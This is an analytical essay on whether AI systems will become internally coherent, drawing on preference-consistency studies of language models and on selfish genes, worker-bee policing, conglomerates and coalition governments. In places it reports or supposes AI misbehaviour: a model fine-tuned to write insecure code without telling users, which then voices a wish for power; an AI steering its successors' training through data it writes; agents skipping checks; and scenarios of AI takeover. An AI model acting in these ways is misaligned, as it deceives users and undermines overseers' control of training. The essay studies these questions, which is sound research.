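Graham and colleagues tried to rule out both explanations. They wrote 175 short questions with a clear answer or high stakes, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. Each model answered every question 20 times. A separate AI model sorted the answers into groups, separating two answers only if no single agent could sincerely hold both positions.

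The test covered 16 ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. On average, the models took the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, on a scale where an even split between two positions counts as 2. A model would score about the same if it gave one contradictory answer out of 20 on 30% of the questions and none on the rest. All 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model.

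So recent models seldom contradict themselves on plain questions. But this is a narrow kind of coherence, and Graham and colleagues acknowledge that developers train models to give particular answers to many questions like these. A model could do well on this test and still be inconsistent about matters its developers gave it no guidance on.

Models given extra training on one narrow habit, which researchers create to study how AI systems go wrong, were much less coherent. One version of GPT-4.1, trained to write insecure code without telling the user, took about 2.4 different positions per question and gave five incompatible accounts of itself when asked who it was. When asked whether it had any goals its developers had not intended, it sometimes said it wanted power and sometimes said it wanted to improve the world by breaking rules.

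Graham and colleagues suspect that such models make excuses for bad behaviour because the original model's harmless tendencies are still active alongside the new ones. Of the results here, this comes closest to conflict between parts of a model, but the explanation is speculative because the researchers did not examine the models' inner workings. The extra training may simply have damaged the model, whose score on a mathematics test fell by 16 percentage points. In two other narrowly trained models, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary training data kept the answers consistent.

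### Choosing between outcomes

A model can give the same answer every time and still have circular preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for these in 23 models, using 500 statements such as "You receive a pet parrot". The models saw two statements at a time and said which they preferred. As with genes, "prefer" here describes only a pattern of choices. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three statements would form a cycle, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice are circular. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did.

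The choices of larger models also fitted a single utility scale better, but that scale only moderately predicted what the models said in other settings. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility a little over 60% of the time.

These were stated preferences, and the choices had no consequences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. When the models chose which of two questions to answer, the more capable ones had fewer preference cycles (correlation −0.67).

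Part of this trend may come from weak models that tend to pick whichever option is in a certain position. Without the most biased models, the correlation was −0.60 for questions but only −0.25 for professional tasks, where 13 models remained and the result could easily be chance. Circular choices are incoherent behaviour whatever causes them, as Wang and colleagues argue, but they are not evidence of conflicting goals if they come from a habit such as picking the first option.

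### Better versions of the same outcome

A consistent agent that prefers one option to another should also prefer an improved version of that option. If a model chooses "a river becomes clean enough to fish in" over some other benefit, it should also choose "a river becomes clean enough to drink from" over that benefit. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, turned each of 100 statements from Mazeika and colleagues into seven versions, ordered from least to most desirable. The models compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each.

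This gives one curve of seven win rates for each pairing of a ladder with a comparison statement, for a total of 3,000 curves per model. A curve is in order if the win rate never falls from one step to the next. The table also shows how many curves had a statistically clear trend. "Reasoning" means the model wrote out its thinking before choosing.

| Model | In order, without reasoning | In order, with reasoning | Clear trend, without reasoning | Clear trend, with reasoning |
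|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |

The full GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller Mini, so size did not reliably help. Misunderstanding the ladders does not explain GPT-5.4's result, because it picked the better of two versions from the same ladder 99.4% of the time when it compared them directly with reasoning on.

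A curve fails the test if a better version wins even one fewer of its 20 comparisons than the version below it. But a flat curve passes, even if the model rejects all seven versions every time. With reasoning, all four models in the table had more curves in order but fewer with a clear trend. Flatter curves may therefore explain part of the improvement from reasoning and part of Opus 4.6's high score. A flat curve can be reasonable, since even the best version may be worth less than the alternative, but it is weak evidence that the model ranks the versions correctly.

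The failures were concentrated in certain subjects. With reasoning on, the models kept 89% of curves in order for statements about life and species, but only 39% for statements about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues think the models are reproducing real disagreements in the text they learned from. They argue that random imprecision would have affected all subjects equally.

### Several rankings in one model

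A model that has learned from people who disagree might make choices based on several rankings, each consistent in itself. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this on seven openly available models, all much smaller than the leading ones. The models compared jokes, moral dilemmas, the populations of cities and the half-lives of atoms.

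In the moral dilemmas, a runaway car had to hit one of two people. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. If a model had one ranking and made random slips, it would also produce some cycles like this, but the models produced more and stronger cycles than such slips could explain. The cycles remained when the researchers kept the wording and order of the options fixed.

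A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking. In this account, the model draws one of its rankings at random for each answer, so its combined choices can be circular, like a committee's votes. Chawla and colleagues call this a "parliament of thoughts". On the moral dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B behaved as if it had about five equally weighted rankings, and Gemma 4 31B behaved as if it had one. On jokes, Gemma 4 appeared to have about three. The high estimates are less certain, because the method worked well only up to four rankings in trials on artificial data.

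These rankings need not be subagents with conflicting goals. Explaining OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations, which are a matter of fact, also took about five rankings. Chawla and colleagues claim only that the models behave as if they had several rankings. They also don't test whether any ranking gains influence that the others lose, as a driving chromosome gains offspring that its rival loses.

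### Irrelevant options and different wording

Some inconsistencies appear only when a question changes in a way that should not affect the answer. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between investments that differed in expected return and risk. No model preferred an investment with both a lower expected return and a higher risk. When a model preferred A to B and B to C, it also preferred A to C at least 86% of the time, and four models always did.

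But in every model, adding a third investment that was plainly worse changed the odds of choosing one of the first two over the other. This violates what economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a different condition from the independence axiom in the first section. The effect usually matters only when the model rates two options almost equally, but someone who controls the list could use a decoy to influence a close decision.

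Language models' moral judgments depend much more on the form of the question than on chance. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates the two effects by asking models about the same dilemmas in several forms. For the median of 23 model configurations, the form of the question accounted for about 90% of the variation in verdicts across forms, and differences between repeated answers accounted for about 10%. A test that only repeats an identical question would miss most of this variation.

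Graham and colleagues varied the framing of 20 mostly factual questions, for example by adding a tip or a threat. Each ordinary model kept the same position on at least 17 of them. Models therefore seem to be more sensitive to wording when a question has no agreed answer.

Models can also be inconsistent about facts, like the coalition that accepted both reasons for building a railway and then refused to build it. *Same Place, Different Answer* (2026) examines how two very recent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7, made estimates for 30 census districts and for the smaller areas within them. In single runs, the sum of a model's estimates for the smaller areas typically differed from its estimate for the whole district by 12% to 19%. Averaging several runs still left a gap too large for random variation to explain. Such incoherent beliefs could lead an agent to bad decisions even if its goals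 were consistent.

### Preferences that do not work as incentives

A consistent ranking may also have little effect on what a model does elsewhere. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. The resulting rankings were consistent enough to predict 94% of further choices.

The models then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. In one version of each task, winning would bring about an outcome the model had ranked high, and in the other an outcome it had ranked low. Three AI judges compared the two pieces without knowing which was which. They favoured the piece written for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

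The models had room to improve, since the judges favoured their work 76.8% of the time when the instructions stressed the importance of doing well. The consequences of winning could also change the quality of the work. When winning would fund something harmful, the judges favoured the model's work only 40.5% of the time over work for a competition with no stated consequence.

This counts against treating the rankings as goals that the models pursue wherever they can. It is weaker evidence of incoherence, because a good translator might work equally hard for every client while liking some more than others. The models may also have doubted that anyone would fund the promised outcome. Wang and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem, because the model's choice determined which task it did next.

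### Longer tasks

An agent that keeps undoing its own work will not finish a long project, so the length of the tasks that models complete is another sign of coherence. The research organization METR (2025) estimates this length, measuring each task by how long it takes people. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's time horizon is the task length at which its chance of success is 50%.

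The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and nearly two hours for o3 in 2025. A 2026 forum post also called *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024.

Suppose a model has the same chance every hour of making a mistake from which it does not recover. To finish half of its eight-hour tasks, it must keep that chance to about 8.3% (1 − 0.5^(1/8)). For it to finish half of its 80-hour tasks, the chance must be about 0.9%. So for its horizon to grow tenfold, the model must make about a tenth as many unrecovered mistakes per hour, either by making fewer mistakes or by correcting more of them.

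The longest horizons are hard to measure. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, and by November 2025 leading models could complete many of them. METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but had timed people on only five of these. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the estimate was 2.3 times the central figure, which is a wide margin but small compared with tenfold growth in a year.

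Longer horizons are compatible with the finding that error-incoherence rises with the length of reasoning, because error-incoherence describes only the failures. A model could complete half of its day-long tasks and still have high error-incoherence if it failed the other half in a different way each time.

Completing long tasks also requires a different kind of coherence from having consistent preferences. A comment under the February critique distinguishes absolute coherence, the ability to put many things together, from relative coherence, how well an agent's parts work together compared with how well they could. The commenter thinks Google is probably less coherent in the relative sense than when it had ten employees, although it can now do far more. Similarly, a language model could complete longer and longer tasks while its choices across tasks fit no single ranking. METR's tasks don't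 test for such a ranking, because in each one the model only has to pursue the goal it is given.

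## What decides whether internal conflict persists

Tests on language models measure only how consistently a model behaves today. The genomes, companies and governments described earlier are better evidence of what happens to a divided system after long competition.

| Case | How a part gains | Measured cost to the whole | What contains the conflict | Selection between wholes | Course of the conflict |
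|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse t haplotype | Disables rival sperm | Litters about 40% smaller when both parents are carriers | Competition between males; no clear suppressor in the wild | Strong only where females mate with several males | Perhaps two million years old, but gone from the barn that Manser and colleagues studied |
| Fruit fly SD | Kills rival sperm | 104 offspring per male, against 225 with a suppressor, in crosses by Chang and colleagues | Common suppressors; harmful mutations on SD | Strong | Renewed as new types of SD replace old ones |
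| Imprinted growth genes | Change how much a fetus takes from its mother | Unknown | Opposing genes in the same body | Strong, but partly a cause of the conflict | Apparently stable |
| Conglomerates | Divisions lobby for money | Uncertain; most of the 13–15% discount probably has other causes | Headquarters; sale of divisions | Weak | Shrinking where businesses are unrelated |
| German company boards | Workers vote for pay and jobs | No clear loss with a third of seats; market-to-book ratio 26% lower with half | Shareholder majority; repeated bargaining | Ordinary competition, but no legal way out | Stable by law |
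| Coalition governments | Ministers favour their own voters | Earlier collapse when the economy worsens; probably higher spending | Written agreements; checks in parliament | Cabinets fall often, but new coalitions replace them | Renewed at elections |

The effects are measured on different scales, so the table can't rank the cases by harm. A smaller litter is a plain loss, while a lower share value may partly reflect money that moved from shareholders to workers. But the table is still evidence against the simplest form of the coherence argument, in which stronger selection between organisms or organizations means less conflict within them. Mice and flies compete much harder than cabinets do, yet their genomes contain some of the oldest and most harmful conflicts in the table.

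### Success that bypasses the whole

A part can keep harming the whole if it can succeed even if the whole does not. The t haplotype gets into most of a male's offspring, a weak division draws on the profits of strong ones, and a party can take votes from its coalition partners.

Closing off such routes removes most of the conflict. In an organism that reproduces by copying itself, every gene reaches every offspring, so a gene that reduces its carrier's offspring by 1% leaves 1% fewer copies of itself. *The resolution of evolutionary conflicts within species* (Ågren, Arnqvist and Rowe, 2024) reports that conflicts are virtually absent from the genomes of such organisms. But even a little gene transfer between organisms can be enough for selfish genetic elements to spread, according to *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* (Ågren, Davies and Foster, 2019).

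Cells in a body can also multiply at the body's expense, as cancer cells do. In many animals, the cells that will become eggs or sperm separate from the rest early in development, and after that a fast-growing skin or liver cell cannot pass its genes to the next generation. In a comparison of 138 species described in the 2024 article by Ågren and colleagues, those with early separation had more types of cell. Growing from a single cell, which makes the body's cells genetically alike, was not linked to the number of cell types. Animals account for most of the pattern, so it may not hold for other kinds of life.

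### When suppression costs too much

In Scott and West's model, a suppressor spreads only if it does less harm than the element it blocks. Suppression can cause harm in real organisms. About half of the human genome comes from transposable elements, stretches of DNA that copy themselves into new places. Cells silence many of these elements with chemical marks, but the marks can spread to neighbouring genes and disrupt them.

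When suppression places little burden on the organism, it can evolve quickly. American fruit flies took less than 40 years to silence a newly arrived transposable element called P. The alpine plant *Arabis alpina*, by contrast, seems to have lost control of one class of these elements, and its transposable elements now contain more DNA than the entire genomes of related species.

A species may never be free of conflict, even if suppression is quick. Price and colleagues describe a driving X chromosome called *Paris* that spread from southeast Africa as far as Egypt in about two decades. In each population it reached, females soon outnumbered males. Suppressors followed within years and restored the balance, but by then *Paris* had spread to other populations. The conflict was short in any one place but continued across the species.

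### When harm to the whole hardly matters

Selection between wholes can be weak even when individuals die in large numbers. Suppose a female conceives ten young, half of them with a selfish element, but has food for only six. If the element does nothing, an average of three of the six survivors have it. If it kills four of the five embryos that lack it, she still raises six young, but five of them have the element. If she had food for all ten, she would lose 40% of her young to the same killing, and the element would gain nothing, because five young would have it either way.

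Biologists call selection soft when each death makes room for another individual. In *The Ecological Theatre of Selfish Elements*, Schenkel, Patten and Ågren examine three kinds of selfish element and conclude that softer selection allows more extreme selfishness to evolve. Similarly, profits from a conglomerate's other divisions can make up for the waste in one.

Selection on the driving X chromosome of *Drosophila pseudoobscura* varies from place to place. The chromosome makes up as much as 30% of X chromosomes near the border between the United States and Mexico, becomes rarer towards the north, and is absent in Canada. Females in the north mate with more males, which puts male carriers at a disadvantage, as it does with t in mice. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model that included only the difference in mating did not produce stable frequencies. Females with two copies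 also have fewer than half as many offspring as other females, which helps limit the chromosome's frequency.

### Rules that bring the factions back

Some conflicts would return even if selection removed every current example. Proportional elections keep producing parliaments without a majority party, and German law keeps workers on the boards of older corporations. Sexual reproduction also keeps recreating conflict within genomes, because each new animal combines genes from a mother and a father who may have no other offspring together.

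Ågren and colleagues also argue, in their 2024 article, that most mechanisms that resolve a conflict deal with its effects and leave its source in place. Silencing one transposable element does nothing about the others, and a species that has resolved a conflict between the sexes over one gene still has two sexes with different needs. If the source remains, selection has to keep removing conflict, whereas the coherence argument usually treats conflict as a defect that selection has to remove only once.

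### Bees that eat one another's eggs

Honeybee colonies are known for harmony, so they are a good test of whether enforcement can contain a conflict without removing its source. The colony is the whole, and the bees are its parts. The queen lays nearly all the eggs, and her daughters, the workers, raise them. Workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into males.

A male bee has only one copy of each gene, so he gives the same genes to all his daughters. Two workers with the same father share all of their father's genes and on average half of their mother's, for a relatedness of 3/4. Half-sisters have a relatedness of 1/4. If a queen mates with n males who father equal shares of her daughters, the average relatedness between workers is

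r = 1/4 + 1/(2n).

A worker's son has a 1/2 chance of carrying any given gene of hers. The chance is 1/4 for her brother, who is the queen's son, and r/2 for another worker's son, where r is the average relatedness between workers. If the workers all have one father, r/2 is 3/8, so a worker is more closely related to her sisters' sons than to her brothers. With ten fathers, r/2 is 0.15, so she is more closely related to her brothers. She leaves the most copies of her genes if she lays eggs herself and stops her sisters from laying.

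Honeybee queens mate with ten or more males. In 1989, Ratnieks and Visscher showed experimentally that workers discriminate strongly against eggs laid by other workers, which biologists call worker policing. According to *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs*, workers kill about 98% of worker-laid eggs. They also remove some of the queen's eggs by mistake. When researchers left the queen's eggs where she had laid them, workers removed 9.6% of those in cells for males and 4.1% of those in cells for workers over two days. The queen soon replaced most of them, so policing does the colony little harm. Early experiments had suggested that workers destroyed about half of the queen's eggs, but researchers had moved those eggs with forceps, mostly into unrelated colonies.

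Only about one male in a thousand is a worker's son. If 2% of worker-laid eggs survive and nearly all of the queen's do, workers must lay roughly 5% of the eggs that could become males. So some workers keep trying to reproduce, even though they rarely succeed.

### What bees do when policing stops

Without policing, many more workers should lay. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, work out how many. Suppose that e workers lay eggs and do nothing else, while w workers do all the work. A worker who switches to laying gets about 1/e of the colony's males as her own sons, in place of males who are less closely related to her. But the colony loses 1/w of its labour and raises fewer young. In a large colony, the gain and loss balance when the share of workers that lay is

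(1 − r)/(1 + r).

With ten fathers this is 0.7/1.3, or 54%, and with one father it is 14%. Some laying is therefore expected even among very close relatives.

Honeybees provide a natural test of policing, because it stops when a colony has lost its queen and cannot replace her. About 40% of workers then lay eggs, fairly close to the predicted 54%, compared with 0.01% to 0.1% in colonies with a queen. *When Resistance Is Useless* (2004) explains why policing reduces the number of workers that try to lay as well as the number of eggs that survive. A worker whose eggs will almost certainly die does better to work instead. She keeps the ability to lay, though, and may use it once policing ends.

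The pattern holds across species. In *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp and found that fewer workers laid eggs in species where policing killed more of the workers' eggs. In species whose workers were more closely related, more workers laid eggs in colonies with a queen, apparently because close relatives police less, but fewer did in colonies without one. Ten species is a small sample, but relatedness alone could not easily explain this reversal.

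Biologists agree less about why policing evolved. In *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, Hammond and Keller (2004) stress that colonies are less efficient when workers lay eggs, and they found no effect of relatedness on who produced the males in 50 species. A later analysis of 90 species did find an effect. Workers' sons made up 0.14% of males where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, and 14% where the reverse was true. Yet some hornets police even though their queens usually mate once, so efficiency probably matters too.

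The same colonies also have a conflict over which larvae become queens. If honeybee larvae could choose, about 56% should develop into queens, but workers control their food and only about 0.01% do. In the stingless bee *Melipona*, queens and workers grow in identical sealed cells, so workers can't control what a larva becomes. Up to 20% of females become queens, as the theory predicts. The workers kill nearly all of them, but the colony has already used food to raise them, so enforcement at that stage saves little.

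Policing can also fail. Some workers of the Cape honeybee, a South African subspecies, lay eggs that other workers don't destroy, possibly because the eggs smell like a queen's. Their descendants can cause whole colonies to collapse. Theory also gives reason to expect imperfect policing. In *The enforcement of cooperation by policing*, full policing no longer evolves once the model includes harm that policing can't undo.

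### The paradox of the organism

An animal normally behaves as if its parts had one purpose, although it contains selfish genetic elements and may develop cancer. Biologists call this the paradox of the organism. Patten, Schenkel and Ågren (2023) give three explanations in *Adaptation in the face of internal conflict*. Some selfish elements limit themselves, as one that kills rival sperm does when no rivals are left. The parts also share many interests, and enforcement restrains much of the remaining conflict.

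In their 2019 review, Ågren and colleagues argue that enforcement matters most. They argue that sharing a body is a weak protection against selfish elements, although it is often given as the reason genes cooperate. A shared body matters more because the other genes benefit from protecting it. Elephants, for example, have many more cells than humans but die of cancer less often, possibly because they have extra copies of a gene that makes damaged cells die.

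Enforcement can work even between species that reproduce separately. The bobtail squid has an organ lit by bacteria, which each generation of squid has to acquire from its surroundings. The squid keeps out most other species and harms bacteria that don't produce light, which eliminates nearly all selfish behaviour. Unlike a party in a coalition, the squid is far more powerful than its partners and controls where they live, which makes enforcement easier.

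Some philosophers and biologists doubt that the paradox is real. A Publishers Weekly (2025) review of *The Paradox of the Organism*, a collection edited by Ågren and Patten, describes one contributor's view that selfish parts such as cancers are separate from the organism and its interests. That would make organisms unified almost by definition, so the claim that selection unifies them would yield no predictions. A tumour also harms an animal whether or not it counts as part of the animal.

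The other answers explain why an organism's behaviour can look unified, but a worker bee that stops laying because her eggs would die still has different interests from her sisters.

### The wholes that are missing

All this evidence comes from systems that lasted long enough for someone to study them. A driving sex chromosome can destroy its population by leaving too few males or females. *Intrinsically weak sex chromosome drive through sequential asymmetric meiosis* simulated an X chromosome whose male carriers have only daughters. The population grew briefly and then died out, but with weaker drive it could avoid extinction. Biologists are therefore more likely to find populations whose drivers are weak, suppressed or otherwise held back.

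In *A CRISPR–Cas9 gene drive targeting doublesex causes complete population suppression*, Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues (2018) engineered a selfish element for malaria mosquitoes that inserts itself into a gene females need to develop normally. Females with two copies can't feed on blood or lay eggs, but males are unharmed and keep passing it on. *Driving down malaria transmission with engineered gene drives* reports that the element reached every mosquito within 7 to 11 generations, and the caged laboratory populations collapsed. In a later experiment, *Gene-drive suppression of mosquito populations in large cages*, populations in more natural conditions died out within a year. No resistance evolved in either experiment. The researchers had targeted DNA that can hardly change without ceasing to work, so mutations that would have blocked the element were probably harmful themselves.

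These collapses are a problem for the coherence argument, even though the mosquitoes with internal conflict disappeared. The element spread until every mosquito carried it, and then they all died, so mosquitoes without the element did not outcompete those with it. In the wild, unaffected mosquitoes from elsewhere might move in, but that would be selection between populations, which is usually much slower than selection between individuals.

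Some badly affected populations survive. In the African butterfly *Acraea encedon*, bacteria that pass from mother to offspring kill males. *Suppression of Wolbachia-mediated male-killing in the butterfly Hypolimnas bolina* notes that observers in the 1920s found populations with 20 females for every male, and later surveys found the same. No suppressor of the male-killing seems to have spread.

Other conflicts are missing from the record because they are hard to see. Presgraves and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that biologists can easily miss a driver if its effects are weak or the whole population already carries it. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often conflict arises or how it usually ends.

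The problem is smaller for some of the human organizations. Records of new German companies include those that failed, and lists of cabinets include those that fell within weeks, but not coalitions that never formed because the parties disagreed too much. Scharfstein's sample included only conglomerates that had survived until 1979, so it left out any that internal conflict had already broken up.

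## Whether the evidence carries over to AI systems

Someone who expects capable AI systems to stay internally divided could argue from genomes, companies and governments like this:

1. These systems still contain internal conflict after long competition.
2. The conflict lasts because some parts can succeed at the expense of the whole, and because remedies are too harmful or never arise.
3. Capable AI systems will also have parts that can succeed at the expense of the whole.
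4. Whatever shapes AI systems will be no better at removing conflict than natural selection and markets have been.

The first two claims hold up fairly well, with exceptions such as the Zurich barn where the t haplotype died out. But evidence from mice and conglomerates does not establish the last two, which depend on how people make AI systems.

### What could select for coherent AI

Training is the closest thing AI systems have to natural selection. Language models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer scores the network's output, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the score, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that improves the score. It repeats this many thousands of times. This method, called gradient descent, has an advantage over natural selection because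 it works out a correction for every weight at every step, whereas a suppressor of the t haplotype can spread only if the right mutation happens to arise.

Developers can also select among models by training several versions, releasing the one they like best and reusing the methods that produced it. This is closer to dog breeding than to evolution in the wild, because breeders can favour obedience over traits that would help the animal survive alone. A developer may well prefer a model that adapts to each customer's wishes over one that pursues the same ends everywhere.

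Customers then choose among the released models, mainly by price and the quality of the work. Factories with about half the productivity of their best competitors stay in business, so a model that wastes effort on internal conflict could presumably survive too if it were cheap or unusually skilled. Competition may eliminate inefficient models faster than inefficient factories, though, because a company can copy its best model exactly, as many times as it likes.

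An AI system might also notice its own waste and change itself, by influencing its training or helping to design its successor. Genes can't do anything like this, but companies do when they sell a troublesome division. Several arguments below depend more on this possibility than on competition.

### Parts with no offspring of their own

The t haplotype lasts because it gets into more than its fair share of a male's offspring. If a group of weights lowers a network's score, gradient descent will tend to weaken it, and the group can't make up for this by getting into more networks than neighbouring weights do. In this respect a network resembles an organism that reproduces by copying itself, and biologists find almost no conflict in the genomes of such organisms.

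This is the biggest difference between AI and the other cases, and it makes claim 3 look false for a single network trained on a single score. But training can only remove harm that affects the score, so it doesn't correct a tendency that matters only in situations absent from training. Gradient descent also makes small changes, so a wasteful arrangement can survive if every small change to it makes the score worse.

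Developers usually train a model for several goals at once. Kulveit (2024), in *Hierarchical Agency*, suggests thinking of the model as a collection of smaller AIs, one tracking helpfulness to the user, another harmlessness, and so on. If the developers score each goal and always add the scores in the same proportions, the model still receives a single number to improve. Its tendencies may then conflict, as hunger and tiredness do in an animal, and still produce one consistent ranking of options.

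The result can differ when the proportions vary. Suppose the scores for programming tasks penalize slowness heavily, so a model learns to spend at most one minute to prevent an error. The scores for written reports hardly depend on speed, so the model learns to spend up to ten minutes to prevent an error there. An agent that does both jobs under one time limit may skip five two-minute checks that would each have prevented an error in its code, then spend the same ten minutes preventing one error in a report. This is the hospital administrator's mistake from the first section, and training may never correct it if developers score the two jobs separately. No part gains at another's expense, so the agent is incoherent without having the kind of conflict found in genomes.

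### How a tendency could spread by itself

Parts of an AI could gain a route of their own if the AI influenced its training. In *Coalitional agency*, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, lists several ways an AI might do this. It could select or write its own training data. It could choose what to try during training, or how to think, in order to influence which behaviours training reinforces. It could also persuade people to change the training.

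Writing the data comes closest to drive. Suppose that a harmful tendency appears in 2% of a model's ordinary answers but in 3% of the examples it writes for its successor, and that the successor picks up the tendency in the same proportion as the examples. The tendency then grows by half with each new model, even if every model is slightly worse at its work than the last. If developers filter out a share f of the examples that show it, the tendency spreads while it is rare only if

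1.5 × (1 − f) > 1,

so a filter that catches more than a third of them would stop it. The filter acts like a suppressor, and like a suppressor it may also do some harm, by removing useful examples. This is a hypothetical case, and Ngo is describing what could happen in the long term. It does show that the difference between training and natural selection could shrink as AI systems take over more of the work of training their successors.

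Teams of AI agents are another exception. Copies of one model have the same weights, much as the cells of a body have the same genes, but developers can still give them separate interests by scoring each one separately. Suppose one agent writes code and another tests it. If the first agent skips some checks, it gains 2 points by avoiding work, and the second loses 5 points because it has more work to do. The first agent learns to skip the checks if developers train each agent on its own score, but learns to do them if developers train both on the total, because skipping them lowers the total by 3 points. When the agents belong to different companies, there may be nobody who can score them together.

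The evidence from firms and coalition governments therefore applies better to teams of agents than to a single network, though it applies only loosely even to teams. AI agents have no salaries to protect and no outside job offers, unless someone sets up an equivalent, so much of the lobbying that troubles conglomerates would have no obvious cause.

### More unified than people

Kaj Sotala, who has written at length about the human mind as a collection of subagents, responded to an argument that any sufficiently complex system has too much internal conflict to pursue one goal. If so, people could worry less about a single AI taking over the world. Sotala agrees that internal conflict is a real problem for such systems but thinks it offers little lasting reassurance about an AI takeover.

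People and organizations already act largely as if they had unified goals, and some people are much more unified than others. Sotala thinks trauma makes people less unified, while therapy and some kinds of meditation can make them more unified. Someone designing a mind could build in mechanisms with similar effects. Sotala also thinks some human inconsistency evolved for social reasons. If other people punish a trait, it helps to suppress it in public but keep the desire to express it in private. An AI trained for one goal would have no such incentive, but one trained to give socially acceptable answers to every question might have nearly as strong an incentive as people do.

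Sotala expects AI developers to struggle to balance the influence of an AI's parts. The right balance depends on the situation, so he doubts that anyone can calculate it in advance. He imagines an AI in which one subsystem sets the others' priorities. It gives most of the priority to a subsystem working on nanotechnology, which keeps refining minute theoretical details long after they have stopped being useful. The waste continues if the other subsystems can't change the allocation, but if they can, each has an incentive to take control of it and stay in charge.

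The problem is who controls the enforcement. Honeybees largely avoid it because thousands of workers police one another and no single worker controls the rest. It is not obvious how to build an equivalent into an AI.

Sotala concludes that the first superintelligent AI will probably be too divided to take over the world, but that with enough trial and error someone will build one unified enough to do it. For example, if each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a sufficiently unified system, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). Evolution left conflict in genomes despite a huge number of attempts, but no designer was looking for unity, and sexual reproduction keeps recreating the conflict.

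### Gaining capability and gaining coherence

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn doubts that the pressure to make AI more capable will make it coherent. People who want to become more capable typically earn money, befriend powerful people or study, while those who want to become more coherent go on long walks to think about what they have really wanted, or try very different ways of living. Capability is mostly knowledge of the world, whereas coherence requires knowing and changing oneself. Any mind has limited time and computing power, so effort spent on one leaves less for the other.

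1a3orn also argues that children and language models both absorb a vast number of habits from others before they can reflect on any of them. Sorting out the resulting tangle may have no natural end, and some people spend their lives looking for inner unity and accomplish little else.

Some readers replied that 1a3orn had the wrong idea of coherence, which mostly means not undermining your own efforts. By that standard, people who achieve a lot are coherent most of the time, whether or not they meditate. Others argued that tasks require coherence whatever kind of mind does them. Whatever completes a project that takes months and draws on many fields has to keep thousands of actions aimed at the same result. The longer and more varied the project, the more the process has to resemble an agent with that project as its goal. AI companies are deliberately building systems for such projects, which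 on this view means making those systems coherent.

1a3orn largely accepts the point about tasks, but distinguishes the process from the mind. When a language model works on a project, the process includes its instructions, notes and tools. That process can be coherent even if the model's weights contain no lasting goal, and the next customer can start another process with a different aim. One reader objected that a person can be extremely coherent during a chess game, so a similar structure could come to govern the whole mind. 1a3orn replied that this was possible, but that nobody had explained why ordinary training would cause it.

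One attempt at such an explanation is that parts of a mind that plan for the long term might gradually take control from parts that don't, because only the planning parts are trying to affect what the mind later becomes. 1a3orn thinks that training data and surroundings usually shape a mind more than its existing parts do. Training might reward short-term habits, and other parts might combine against a part with long-term plans. Such an alliance would resemble Leigh's parliament of genes, but the idea that habits can form alliances is at least as speculative as the idea that they can plan.

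Part of the disagreement comes from using "coherence" to mean both how little a mind wastes (relative coherence) and how much it can put together (absolute coherence). *Counting-down vs. counting-up coherence* (tsvibt, 2022) describes much the same distinction as counting down from a perfectly efficient agent and counting up from a rock. Suppose a ten-person company produces 9 units when perfect coordination would give 10, and a large one produces 600 when it could produce 1,000. The small company is more coherent counting down, since it wastes 10% of its potential output and the large one wastes 40%, but the large company is far more coherent counting up, since it produces 600 units rather than 9.

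Long tasks require the counting-up kind, but the argument that competition removes internal conflict is about waste, so it needs evidence from counting down.

### Contracts between subagents

Even if an AI starts out divided, its parts might agree to act as one. The researcher John Wentworth has argued on both sides of this question. In *Why Subagents?*, he argued that a system can avoid exploitation without having a single utility function. His main example was a financial market. Suppose the market consists of a cautious trader and a bold one. If prices first move in the bold trader's favour, that trader ends up with more of the money, and the market holds more risky shares. If prices move the other way first, the market holds fewer, even if prices end up at the same level. The market's choices depend on its history, but nobody can drain its money through a cycle of trades, because each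 trader accepts only trades they prefer.

Wentworth then generalized this. If a system leaves some options unranked relative to each other but its preferences never form a cycle, those preferences can be represented as those of a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto.

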